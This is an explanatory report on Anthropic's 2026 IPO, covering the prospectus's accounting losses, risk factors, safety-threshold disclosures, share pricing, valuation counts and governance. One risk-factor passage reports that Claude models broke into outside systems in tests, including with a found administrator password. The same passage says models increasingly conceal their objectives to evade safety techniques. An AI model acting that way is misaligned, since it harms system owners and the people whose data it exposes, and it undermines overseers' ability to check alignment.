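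Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power and also own its shares, while SpaceX and Microsoft are suppliers as well as large customers. According to Huxiu, Anthropic acknowledged in the S-1 that such overlapping ties could create conflicts of interest affecting its access to computing power and the price it pays.

### How a good year produced a $42 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $42.0 billion for 2025, nine times its revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

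Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that can be exchanged for ten shares. While a share is worth $10, the note is worth about $100. If the price rises to $50, the ten shares are worth $500, and so is the note. A company that records its notes at their current value must add the extra $400 to its debt and report a $400 loss, even though it has paid out no cash. When the investor converts the note, the company issues ten shares and the debt disappears.

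Amazon bought $6.2 billion of such notes from Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. As Anthropic's valuation multiplied, so did the recorded value of the notes, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a very large loss.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Net loss | $42.0 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Part due to revaluing notes and similar instruments | $34.3 billion | $72.4 billion |
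| Remaining loss | $7.7 billion | $8.4 billion |

Excluding the revaluation, the 2025 loss was $7.7 billion, well above revenue. Operations did not come close to breaking even until 2026. In the first half of that year, $693 million of the remaining $8.4 billion loss came from operations, and the rest came from items outside day-to-day business.

The revaluation also matters to stockholders. In the example, the investor gets $500 of shares for $100, which shrinks the other owners' stakes, but the company covers the difference with shares and needs no cash. These losses should mostly stop once the notes have become shares. They could return on a smaller scale with new convertible notes. Huxiu describes an arrangement with the chipmaker Broadcom for up to $42 billion of such notes to help pay for leased equipment.

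### Is Anthropic profitable?

On the day of the listing, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) called the company "nowhere near profitable" and cited the $42 billion loss. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had written that "Anthropic is profitable" and cited $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half. Both figures are real, but loss and cash flow are different measures.

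A company can have positive cash flow from operations while making a loss, because paying staff in shares uses no cash and some customers pay in advance. This measure also leaves out money spent on buildings and equipment. Anthropic's adjusted figures, which exclude share-based pay and the donation charges, also show a profit, equal to 15% of third-quarter revenue. Those exclusions make the company look more profitable than it is, since it would have to pay its staff in cash if it stopped giving them shares.

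The operating result is the fairest single measure of the business, and Anthropic had a small operating loss for the first nine months of 2026. Tangermann relied on an old figure that was mostly revaluation. Mowshowitz was closer, but he wrote before Anthropic published its third-quarter operating loss. PitchBook, a firm that tracks private companies, reached much the same view of the first half, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026).

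### The dangers Anthropic described

Every prospectus has a section on risk factors that could cost investors money. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of them in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Mills put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, over four times the length of Meta's.

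Many of the risks Anthropic disclosed are ordinary, such as losing key staff, but its best-known warning is that advanced AI systems developed without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added that people inside the company share this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Other passages are more specific, and tell a reader more:

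- Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions, "may decline as a result".
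- Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing part of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to keep later models safe.
- The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic also conceded that its models might improve faster than its safety measures. Its business depends on having the best models, so commercial pressure makes this more likely.

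### Political risks

Anthropic told investors that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026). The passage did not name President Trump or his administration. Axios thought the subtext was clear and reported that the company had no plans to change its behaviour (quoted in Political Wire, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*, 2026).

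The risk had already become real in February 2026, when Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to agree that the US military could use Claude for any lawful purpose, because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

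Anthropic warned that the dispute could damage its reputation however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. This is an unusually direct example of a PBC's mission costing it money. The company had turned down government business on principle, and it had to tell investors that the financial cost of that decision might keep rising.

### The safety threshold

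The most consequential change to the risk factors concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for this, which the company meets if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two otherwise would. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling to meet the threshold.

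Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the passage through three versions of the S-1:

1. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It also wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
2. On 2 November it admitted that it had already failed to notice one in time, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
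3. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It dropped the sentence about current models.

The day before the last version, Anthropic published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

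It makes sense to count expectations, because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is finished and any precautions come too late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than observations, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also withheld forecasts from the public version of an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saying they could help competitors.

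METR, which had seen unpublished figures, thought Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. It calculated from those figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy sets out plans for closer monitoring of its own AI development, more security research and systematic tests of its models. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

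Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore learned of an important safety judgement from an amended prospectus, eight days before the company priced its shares.

### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz complained that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats aligning its models as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted the appeal of a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

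Anthropic's staff had been blunter in public than "could pose." In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he considered current models low-risk. Dario Amodei has given a probability of 10% to 25% that AI destroys humanity.

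State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted much of this wording seven weeks before the filing. It said Anthropic would describe catastrophe in business terms such as regulation, reputation and lawsuits, and Anthropic largely did. The company warned that a serious incident at any AI company could lead to a public backlash that would "adversely affect our business". But it also included the existential warning, and Nolan and Mills both thought the risk factors might be the wildest in any IPO, though the S-1 is restrained by Anthropic's own standards.

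The law explains much of the restraint. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement contained an important false statement or left out something needed to make it accurate. They do not have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Directors and banks are also liable unless they can show they investigated properly. The usual legal protection for forecasts does not apply to an IPO.

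Lawyers respond by listing many risks and promising little. A long list makes it hard for an investor to claim later that the company failed to disclose a risk that came true. But an admission that Claude itself is likely to cause a particular harm could help people who sue Anthropic over that harm. General warnings about "advanced AI systems" protect the company against investors' claims without giving those people evidence.

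In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as a mere possibility when a political consultancy had already misused it. Fear of a similar lawsuit may explain why Anthropic added an admission on 2 November that it had in the past failed to notice an acceleration.

### Duties after the listing

A listed company must keep its disclosures up to date. Anthropic's first regular report will be its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027, with audited accounts and revised risk factors. Quarterly reports will follow, though they may become half-yearly. President Trump called for that change in September 2025, and the SEC took up the idea.

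Companies must also report certain events within four business days, including major contracts, changes of directors and serious cybersecurity incidents. The list was not written with AI in mind, so if a Claude model broke into another company's systems, as happened in the tests, Anthropic might not have to report it unless its own systems or data were at risk.

The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each periodic report. Starting with the second annual report, the outside auditor must also examine the company's controls over its financial reporting. Nobody audits the safety claims in the same way, but a listed company must have procedures for getting important information to the people who write its reports. At Anthropic, that information includes safety researchers' findings.

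Under Rule 10b-5, investors who trade the shares after the IPO can sue over misleading statements. They must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. The rule covers blog posts, interviews and safety reports as well as formal filings.

### Candour or silence

Boeing's case shows how this applies to safety. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the company assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already identified a safety problem with the plane's flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors.

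Anthropic could face similar claims, and stockholders will find it much easier to sue the company for misdescribing its safety work than for neglecting it. A phrase like "deeply values-driven organization" is too vague to sue over, but a statement that Anthropic tests every model for a particular danger before release is either true or false. If it were false and an accident followed, the share price would probably fall and investors would sue. They would not need the $2 million stake that Delaware requires for a suit over the balancing duty, and they would not have to prove that the board had acted indefensibly.

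This protects the public only incidentally. If Anthropic understated how fast its models were improving, its share price might rise when the truth came out, and buyers would have no loss to claim.

Staying silent is also fairly safe legally. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue under the main part of Rule 10b-5 over pure silence, but can sue if an omission makes a statement misleading. A company therefore takes less legal risk by publishing no safety test results than by publishing most of them, and vague promises are safer than definite ones.

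Anthropic had already moved in that direction before it listed. Its earlier policy included a commitment to pause development under some conditions, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises the company for replacing such commitments with aspirational goals. Anthropic's stated reason was competition, and there is no evidence that its lawyers asked for the change. Still, goals are much harder to sue over than commitments, so Anthropic now has another reason not to return to commitments.

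Listing is therefore likely to lead Anthropic to issue more warnings and make fewer promises. It can't easily stop publishing altogether, because its own policy calls for regular risk reports with outside review, and dropping them would attract attention. But it will face pressure to leave out specifics, such as numerical test results and dated commitments. Outsiders need these most to judge the company's safety, but they are also what a plaintiff's lawyer can use most easily.

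## Setting the price

Anthropic published a price range for its shares on 10 November and settled on $83 eight days later.

### How banks and buyers reach a price

Shares that have never traded on an exchange have no quoted price, so the banks handling an IPO, known as underwriters, work out a price by asking investors what they would pay.

1. They estimate what the company is worth from its accounts, its last private round, the prices of similar listed companies and early talks with large investors. The company then publishes a price range.
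2. During the roadshow, investors tell the banks how many shares they want and, often, the most they would pay. These orders don't yet bind anyone.
3. On the evening before trading starts, the company and its lead banks choose a price at which investors want more shares than are on sale. They then decide who gets how many.

The underwriters buy the shares from the company at a small discount and resell them at the full price. Anthropic's underwriters kept about 56 cents a share, or 0.7% of the price, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a newsletter that works from company filings. They would have earned less than a cent more per share by raising the price a dollar, and a lower price would have pleased investors they do business with all year. So the company has to do most of the arguing for a high price itself.

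Delaware's PBC rules do not mention the price of an offering. The balancing duty would let a board accept a lower price to attract owners who support the mission, but Anthropic has not said it did so.

### From a range of $70 to $78 to a price of $83

On 9 November an Anthropic representative emailed bankers a draft offering about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then emailed again to say the figures were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) collects reports of the mistake, including one attributing it to outside lawyers who sent the wrong documents. The next day Anthropic filed its actual terms, 825 million shares at $70 to $78, and on 17 November it repeated them in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

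The following evening Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 for 980 million shares. Because it had more orders than shares to sell, Anthropic had set the price 12% above the middle of the range and increased the number of shares by 19% from the original plan. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a third more than the original plan would have raised at the middle of the range (about $61 billion).

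In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing stockholders sell shares in the offering. They sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, for about $2 billion.

The total rose above $81.3 billion because Anthropic had given the underwriters an option to buy 147 million more shares at the offer price, a standard arrangement that helps them to steady the market. Underwriters first sell the extra shares to investors without owning them. If the price then falls, they can buy shares on the exchange to deliver, which supports the price. If it rises, they use the option. Anthropic's underwriters used all of it within a day of the start of trading. They had therefore already covered the extra shares when the price fell below $83 the following week, and had less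 reason to buy.

When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering had raised about $93.5 billion with the extra shares, including $91.6 billion for Anthropic before fees. SpaceX raised about $86 billion on the same basis. SpaceX still had the higher valuation, at $1.77 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

### Seven suppliers and Amazon

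Anthropic raised another $26.0 billion on 20 November by selling non-voting Class N shares privately to seven companies. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, the chipmaker AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. That brought the total from both sales to $119.5 billion.

All seven investors had promised to invest a fixed dollar amount at whatever price the offering set. At $83 they got 313 million shares, 38 million fewer than they would have got at the middle of the range. Their purchases are weak evidence that $83 was a fair price, because they committed before the price was set. Several also had a lot to gain from keeping Anthropic well funded. Broadcom, for instance, is due about $125 billion in rent over five years for leased equipment.

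Amazon's position was the reverse, because its convertible notes entitle it to a fixed number of shares. The $6.2 billion it lent converts into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. Those shares were worth $152.8 billion at the offer price, and each $1 increase in the price added $1.8 billion to their value.

Only about a sixth of the notes became shares at the IPO, because a cap on Amazon's ownership limits how many can convert at once. The rest, which represent 1.55 billion shares, remain a debt that Anthropic must keep revaluing, now using the market price of its shares. The paper losses that dominated its accounts while it was private can therefore continue. Each $10 rise in the share price adds about $15 billion to its reported net loss, however well the business is doing.

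### One price and several valuations

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and Anthropic's shares can be counted in several ways. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that when Anthropic published its price range, headlines gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. The lowest figure multiplies the 13.09 billion shares in the filing by the middle of the range. The highest implies about 18 billion shares at $78.

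Bot Mutiny calculated that the price range valued Anthropic at $916 billion to $1.02 trillion, based on 13.09 billion shares. Including the options and share awards that staff held raised the count to 15.93 billion and the top valuation to $1.24 trillion. That count was still about 2 billion shares short of the number needed to reach the largest headline figure.

The final prospectus, filed on the morning of the listing, accounts for the rest by listing every further share that Anthropic could have to issue under its staff plans and other agreements. Cape Fear Advisors calculates a total of 18.14 billion shares.

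| What the count includes | Shares | Valuation at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding under accounting rules, without those in the Public Benefit Fund | 12.37 billion | $1.03 trillion |
| All shares legally outstanding after both sales | 13.22 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| The same, plus the underwriters' extra shares | 13.37 billion | $1.11 trillion |
| Shares outstanding, staff options and awards, Amazon's remaining notes and smaller items | 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion |

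The $1.5 trillion in the news on 18 November was therefore a fully diluted figure, as Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026) noted. Amazon's remaining notes account for nearly a third of the difference between the last count and the 13.22 billion shares outstanding. Most of the rest belongs to staff. The smaller items are shares that Anthropic owes for matching its employees' donations and shares it held back from the sellers of companies it bought.

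The largest count is the most useful for working out what part of Anthropic one share represents. The notes convert at $3.37 a share and staff pay nothing for many of their awards, so most of the shares not yet issued presumably will be one day. The smaller count shows how many shares exist now.

### Paying for revenue

Investors paid about 27 times run-rate revenue in the Series G and about 21 times in the Series H. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the three months between the rounds, but its revenue grew even faster.

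Anthropic reported quarterly revenue in its prospectus, and four times the third-quarter figure is about $68 billion. This is a conservative estimate of its run rate, because a growing company takes in more at the end of a quarter than at the start.

| Date | Valuation | Yearly revenue at that pace | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Series G | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May, Series H | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
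| 18 November, shares outstanding | $1.10 trillion | $68 billion | 16 |
| 18 November, fully diluted | $1.51 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

Valuations in private rounds are usually fully diluted, so the last row is the one to compare with the first two. On that basis, public investors paid about the same multiple as private investors had in May, even though the third-quarter results had shown slower growth. But public investors' shares had some added value because they could be sold the next day, which private investors' shares could not.

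The valuation rose by 56% between the Series H and the IPO, but early investors gained less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) multiplied a June share price by about 16.94 billion fully diluted shares, which implies a price of roughly $59. The rise from $59 to $83 is 41%. Much of the remaining increase in the valuation came from new shares, which raised money without making existing shares worth more.

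### The $2 trillion that people had talked about

Reports in September and October mentioned a valuation of about $2 trillion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an October instalment of the same series, examined what a buyer at that price would need. It assumed that Anthropic's revenue would grow at Alphabet's best ten-year pace, starting from the following year's total.

If the third-quarter slowdown continued and next year's revenue came to about $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over the decade, less than the roughly 5% paid by US government bonds. If revenue came to about $193 billion, the lowest figure implied by the growth rates measured from the S-1, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. The return depended almost entirely on that one year's revenue, and Anthropic's history was too short to determine which figure was closer.

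If the company performs the same either way, a buyer at $1.5 trillion earns about three percentage points more each year than a buyer at $2 trillion. In the weaker case, the return is roughly 5% to 7.5% a year, which is about what the bonds paid or a little more. This assumes that both valuations use the same share count, which the reports of $2 trillion did not make clear. Still, the difference helps explain why investors who had just seen growth slow would refuse $2 trillion and accept $1.5 trillion. Before the pricing, prospective buyers had reportedly discussed only $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

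Investors were also nervous about the wider market. Technology stocks had fallen sharply earlier in November, and Jensen Huang had left as Nvidia's chief executive. The main American indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed. Pricing an offering above its range in such a month indicates strong demand.

### Two weeks of trading

The shares first traded at $111.50, which Euronews said put Anthropic on track for a $2 trillion valuation. They closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day they closed at $88.30, 21% below the first trade.

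The gap between $83 and $111.50 matters most to people who could not get shares in the offering. The offering set aside up to 20% of the original 980 million shares, or 196 million, for small investors. Those who received shares at $83 had a gain at the end of the first day, while those who placed an ordinary order with their broker that morning paid the market price and had a loss.

The shares closed below $83 as late as 25 November. By 3 December they had risen for six sessions in a row and closed at $121.04, 46% above the offer price and nearly 50% above their lowest close, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

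MarketWatch put the company's market value that day at $1.58 trillion. That figure and the $1.5 trillion of two weeks earlier use different share counts, so the apparent gain of about 5% is misleading. On the fully diluted count, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 3 December. Investors were willing to pay the $2 trillion valuation that some people had talked about, though not on the day Anthropic sold its shares.

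### What selling at $83 gave up

Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share for stock that was worth about $97 a share by the end of the day. The difference comes to about $14 billion over 980 million shares, or nearly $16 billion with the underwriters' extra shares. The low price therefore cost Anthropic about 25 times as much as the banks' fee on the same shares, which was about $630 million.

Anthropic gave up ownership rather than cash. At $97 a share, it could have raised the same $91.6 billion by selling about 160 million fewer shares, equal to 1.2% of the company. Every existing stockholder, including the Public Benefit Fund, owns slightly less of the company as a result.

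Companies accept this partly because buyers are risking money on a stock with no trading history and want a lower price in return. Large investors also have little reason to tell the banks honestly how keen they are unless they expect to profit from doing so. A first-day gain of 17% is close to the long-run American average, so Anthropic gave investors roughly the usual percentage discount, on an unusually large sale.

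Setting the price too high can do more harm than setting it too low. Employees see their shares fall in the first week of trading, the company has a harder time selling more stock, and lawsuits become more likely. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can recover only losses below the offer price, so a lower price leaves them less to claim if the S-1 proves misleading.

The $14 billion figure also depends on which day's share price is used. At the 25 November price, Anthropic had sold its shares for slightly more than they were worth, but at the 3 December price it had given up about $43 billion. The company and its banks had to set their price before any of this trading, and it was probably a reasonable guess, since it turned out too high one week and much too low the next.

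### When insiders may sell

The offering included only about 8.4% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, and lock-ups kept most of the rest off the market. Many IPOs release all the locked-up shares at once after about six months, but Anthropic releases them in stages over about a year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which draws on the prospectus.

Staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, equal to more than a quarter of the offering. The number they sold is not publicly known.

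| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million more shares become free to sell |
| 21 December 2026 | Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million more shares |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million more shares |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million more shares |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion more shares |
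| After each later set of results | Further releases, roughly two weeks apart |

By 2 February, about 2.75 billion shares will be tradable, up from the 1.13 billion in the offering. Michael Kramer, a fund manager, wrote in MarketWatch that this supply could hold down the price for a year. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares in all, including those that staff and Amazon have yet to receive.

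But traders have known these dates since the prospectus came out, and anyone who expects heavy selling in February can sell in December. Amazon and Google may also keep their shares once they are free to sell, since they presumably want a close tie with an important customer. Releasing the shares in stages reduces the risk of a steep fall on a single day, and it lets staff raise money for taxes and houses without waiting half a year. Several releases follow soon after results, so insiders will mostly be selling when the public has fresh figures too.

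### Joining the indexes

A newly listed company used to wait months to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. In March 2026 Nasdaq shortened the wait for very large companies to 15 trading days, and SpaceX was one of the first to benefit. On 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join before trading opens on 21 December.

Products that follow the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion, and estimates of how much Anthropic stock they will have to buy differ by a factor of two. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) relayed an estimate of roughly $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from a single fund, Invesco QQQ. JPMorgan expected more than $12 billion, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

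Michael Parekh compared the index funds to force-fed geese, because they must buy the stock regardless of price. He would have preferred the traditional wait of a year or more, which gives a company time to build a record. His complaint is fair on behalf of people whose pensions follow the index, since they will own a stock that moved by nearly half in six sessions. But if the index left out one of the largest companies on the exchange, it would no longer represent the market it is meant to track.

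The funds' buying will probably affect the price less than the headlines suggest. At $121 a share, $6 billion buys about 50 million shares and $12 billion buys about 100 million. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, and insiders will be free to sell up to 303 million more six days before the funds have to buy.

Anthropic would have to wait longer to join the S&P 500. Veiga (2026) reported in *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs* that the index's operator considered and rejected easier rules for very large listings in June. A company must first trade for 12 months, which for Anthropic means November 2027 at the earliest, and must have made a profit over the past year. S&P judges profit by reported net income, so Amazon's notes could keep Anthropic out.

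### Did the governance lower the price?

In June, Axios wrote that Anthropic's PBC status "could cause some investors to discount the stock." Buyers had a second reason to pay less after the founders' plan for extra votes became known in August.

Analysts were unsure how much this would matter. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing and thought the S-1 could lower the score to 5.5 but raise it only to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Most of its open questions concerned the founders' control and the future of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The cover of the S-1 answered the main ones, and there Anthropic called its governance structure "novel".

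Buyers then paid more than the $70 to $78 the banks had proposed. This is only weak evidence against a large discount, because the banks had also read the S-1 and may have accounted for the governance in that range.

The private sale to suppliers is also weak evidence of what the vote was worth. Suppliers paid $83 for shares without votes, the same price the public paid for shares with them, but they had agreed in advance to match the public price and had business reasons to buy. Class N shares also generally become Class A on resale, so the missing vote hardly affects what the next buyer will pay.

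A low value for the vote would make sense in any case. Those who bought in the offering got about 8.4% of the company and 7.3% of the general vote, which is nearly proportional because so many of the other shares have no votes. They can't win a vote while the founders agree, but few of them would have expected to outvote the founders of a successful technology company.

Jay Ritter, who counted the IPOs with several share classes, has also compared the returns on technology IPOs since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, as Lichtenberg reported. This may mean that weak voting rights don't hurt investors, but a discount would produce the same result. If buyers pay too little at the start because they dislike the voting rights, they earn more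 later when the company does well.

Selection could also explain these numbers. Founders can demand extra votes only when investors badly want the shares, so companies with several classes of shares may have been stronger from the start. Ritter's figures can't separate the two explanations. They also describe companies whose founders usually kept a large stake, whereas Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give most of theirs away, and a trust chooses most of the company's board.

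The listing cannot separate them either. A discount of 5% would be about $4 a share, and the price fell by more than three times that between the first trade and the first close. There was also no identical company without a public-benefit purpose that listed on the same day for comparison. Investors in the Series G and Series H had already bought shares in a PBC with an LTBT, so any discount for those features was already in the private prices. The founders' extra votes were new, but they coincided with slower growth, a falling market and the largest sale of shares on record. In the six sessions to 3 December, the price rose by nearly half without any change in governance.

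More PBC listings would help, but a clearer test would be a day when the governance changed and little else did. Examples would be the end of the founders' 50.1% and the first time the trustees' directors overrule management on a decision that costs a lot of money.

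## How the mission or the investors could lose

As far as outsiders know, the directors elected by the LTBT have never overruled Anthropic's management. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "mission guardians" for people whom investors did not choose and who can put a company's stated mission ahead of investors' returns. At Anthropic, the guardians are the trustees, who act through the four directors they can elect. Legal scholars disagree about whether mission guardians are more likely to do too little or too much.

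If guardians do too little, the public is harmed, but there may be no single event to report. Models come out on schedule, safety rules loosen a little at each revision and the share price holds up. Investors can learn overnight that guardians have done too much, when the board dismisses a chief executive or withdraws a product. Sudden failures make the news more often than slow ones, so the known cases probably overrepresent guardians who did too much.

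### Why companies drift towards profit

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how listed companies lose their good intentions, a process they called amoral drift. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a chemical company for well above its market price, and plans to raise profits by dumping waste that the company now treats. A stockholder with a few hundred shares may hate the plan, but those shares won't decide the outcome, so the stockholder feels no responsibility and takes the money. If enough others do the same, the bid succeeds. Boards know this, so they cut the waste treatment themselves to keep the share price up and bidders away.

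Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita first applied this idea to AI companies in December 2023, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review. He argued that AI companies need so much cash that even inventive governance will struggle to restrain the profit motive.

The Harvard note argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their stockholders' power when the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", such as employees paid in shares and large technology companies that both invest in an AI company and supply it. An AI company's best researchers and computing power are harder to replace than a stockholder. The note concludes that both companies will probably drift towards maximising profit whatever their charters require.

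Hart and Zingales had suggested some defences: charter clauses that protect the social aim, shares with unequal votes, and a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic now has a version of each, so it is a good test of whether the pressures described in the Harvard note could still make a company with these defences drift from its social aim.

### What founder control blocks and what it doesn't

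While the founders agree, their control blocks hostile votes and bids almost completely. It protects much less against the need for new capital, because the founders can't make anyone buy new shares. The funds Anthropic had available at the end of September and the money it raised in November total about $264 billion. If revenue covered only its other costs, this would pay for its computing commitments for two to three years. The company could therefore hold back a model for a quarter without needing to raise money, but if it fell behind its rivals for several years, it would need investors when they had least reason to buy.

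Investors who are asked for more money can also demand changes to governance. Fried, for example, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to loosen the agreement that protects its mission if its structure got in the way of a good IPO price. Anthropic would not need to ask a regulator, because its founders and board can change the charter together.

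Anthropic's business partners have lost most of whatever formal power they had over it. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. They still supply Anthropic with computing power, and could raise their prices or favour another customer when a contract ends. But because Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers, each has less influence over it than Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

Staff are harder to resist, because the founders control the votes but can't order an engineer to stay. Employees' options and share awards covered about 2.8 billion shares before the listing, so a $10 fall in the share price cuts their value by roughly $28 billion. Since 19 November, employees have been able to check the share price and see what an unpopular board decision cost them.

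Wealth can also make staff more independent. Someone who has sold enough shares to live on can refuse to work on a project, or resign in protest, at little personal risk. How employees use that independence depends largely on what they want, which may be changing. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that most early employees came from the AI safety community and that the company now has more than 5,000 employees. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

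Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk, another Harvard law professor, have argued that directors favour stockholders partly because investors appoint them and partly because their pay often depends on the share price. The LTBT takes the appointment of four directors away from investors, but it does not by itself stop the company from paying those directors in shares.

Founder control also does not protect against the founders themselves. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press about Silicon Valley "echo chambers" of people who sincerely think their work is good for humanity. Founders who believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead can see almost any competitive step as part of the mission. They could drift far from the mission without ever deciding to put profit first, and giving away 80% of their shares would not prevent that.

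Finally, a safety question may never reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's board can presumably stop a release, since it can dismiss the chief executive, but directors would first have to learn of the problem and decide to step in.

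### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that doing too much is an underrated risk. A company can pay managers for profit, which it can measure, but it can't pay guardians for benefiting humanity because nobody knows how to measure that. If investors also can't remove the guardians, nothing ties the guardians' decisions to the investors' interests or even to the mission. They may then harm both, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

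Their main case is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to leave the social mission and the "essential integrity of the brand" to an eleven-member board. The nine independent directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

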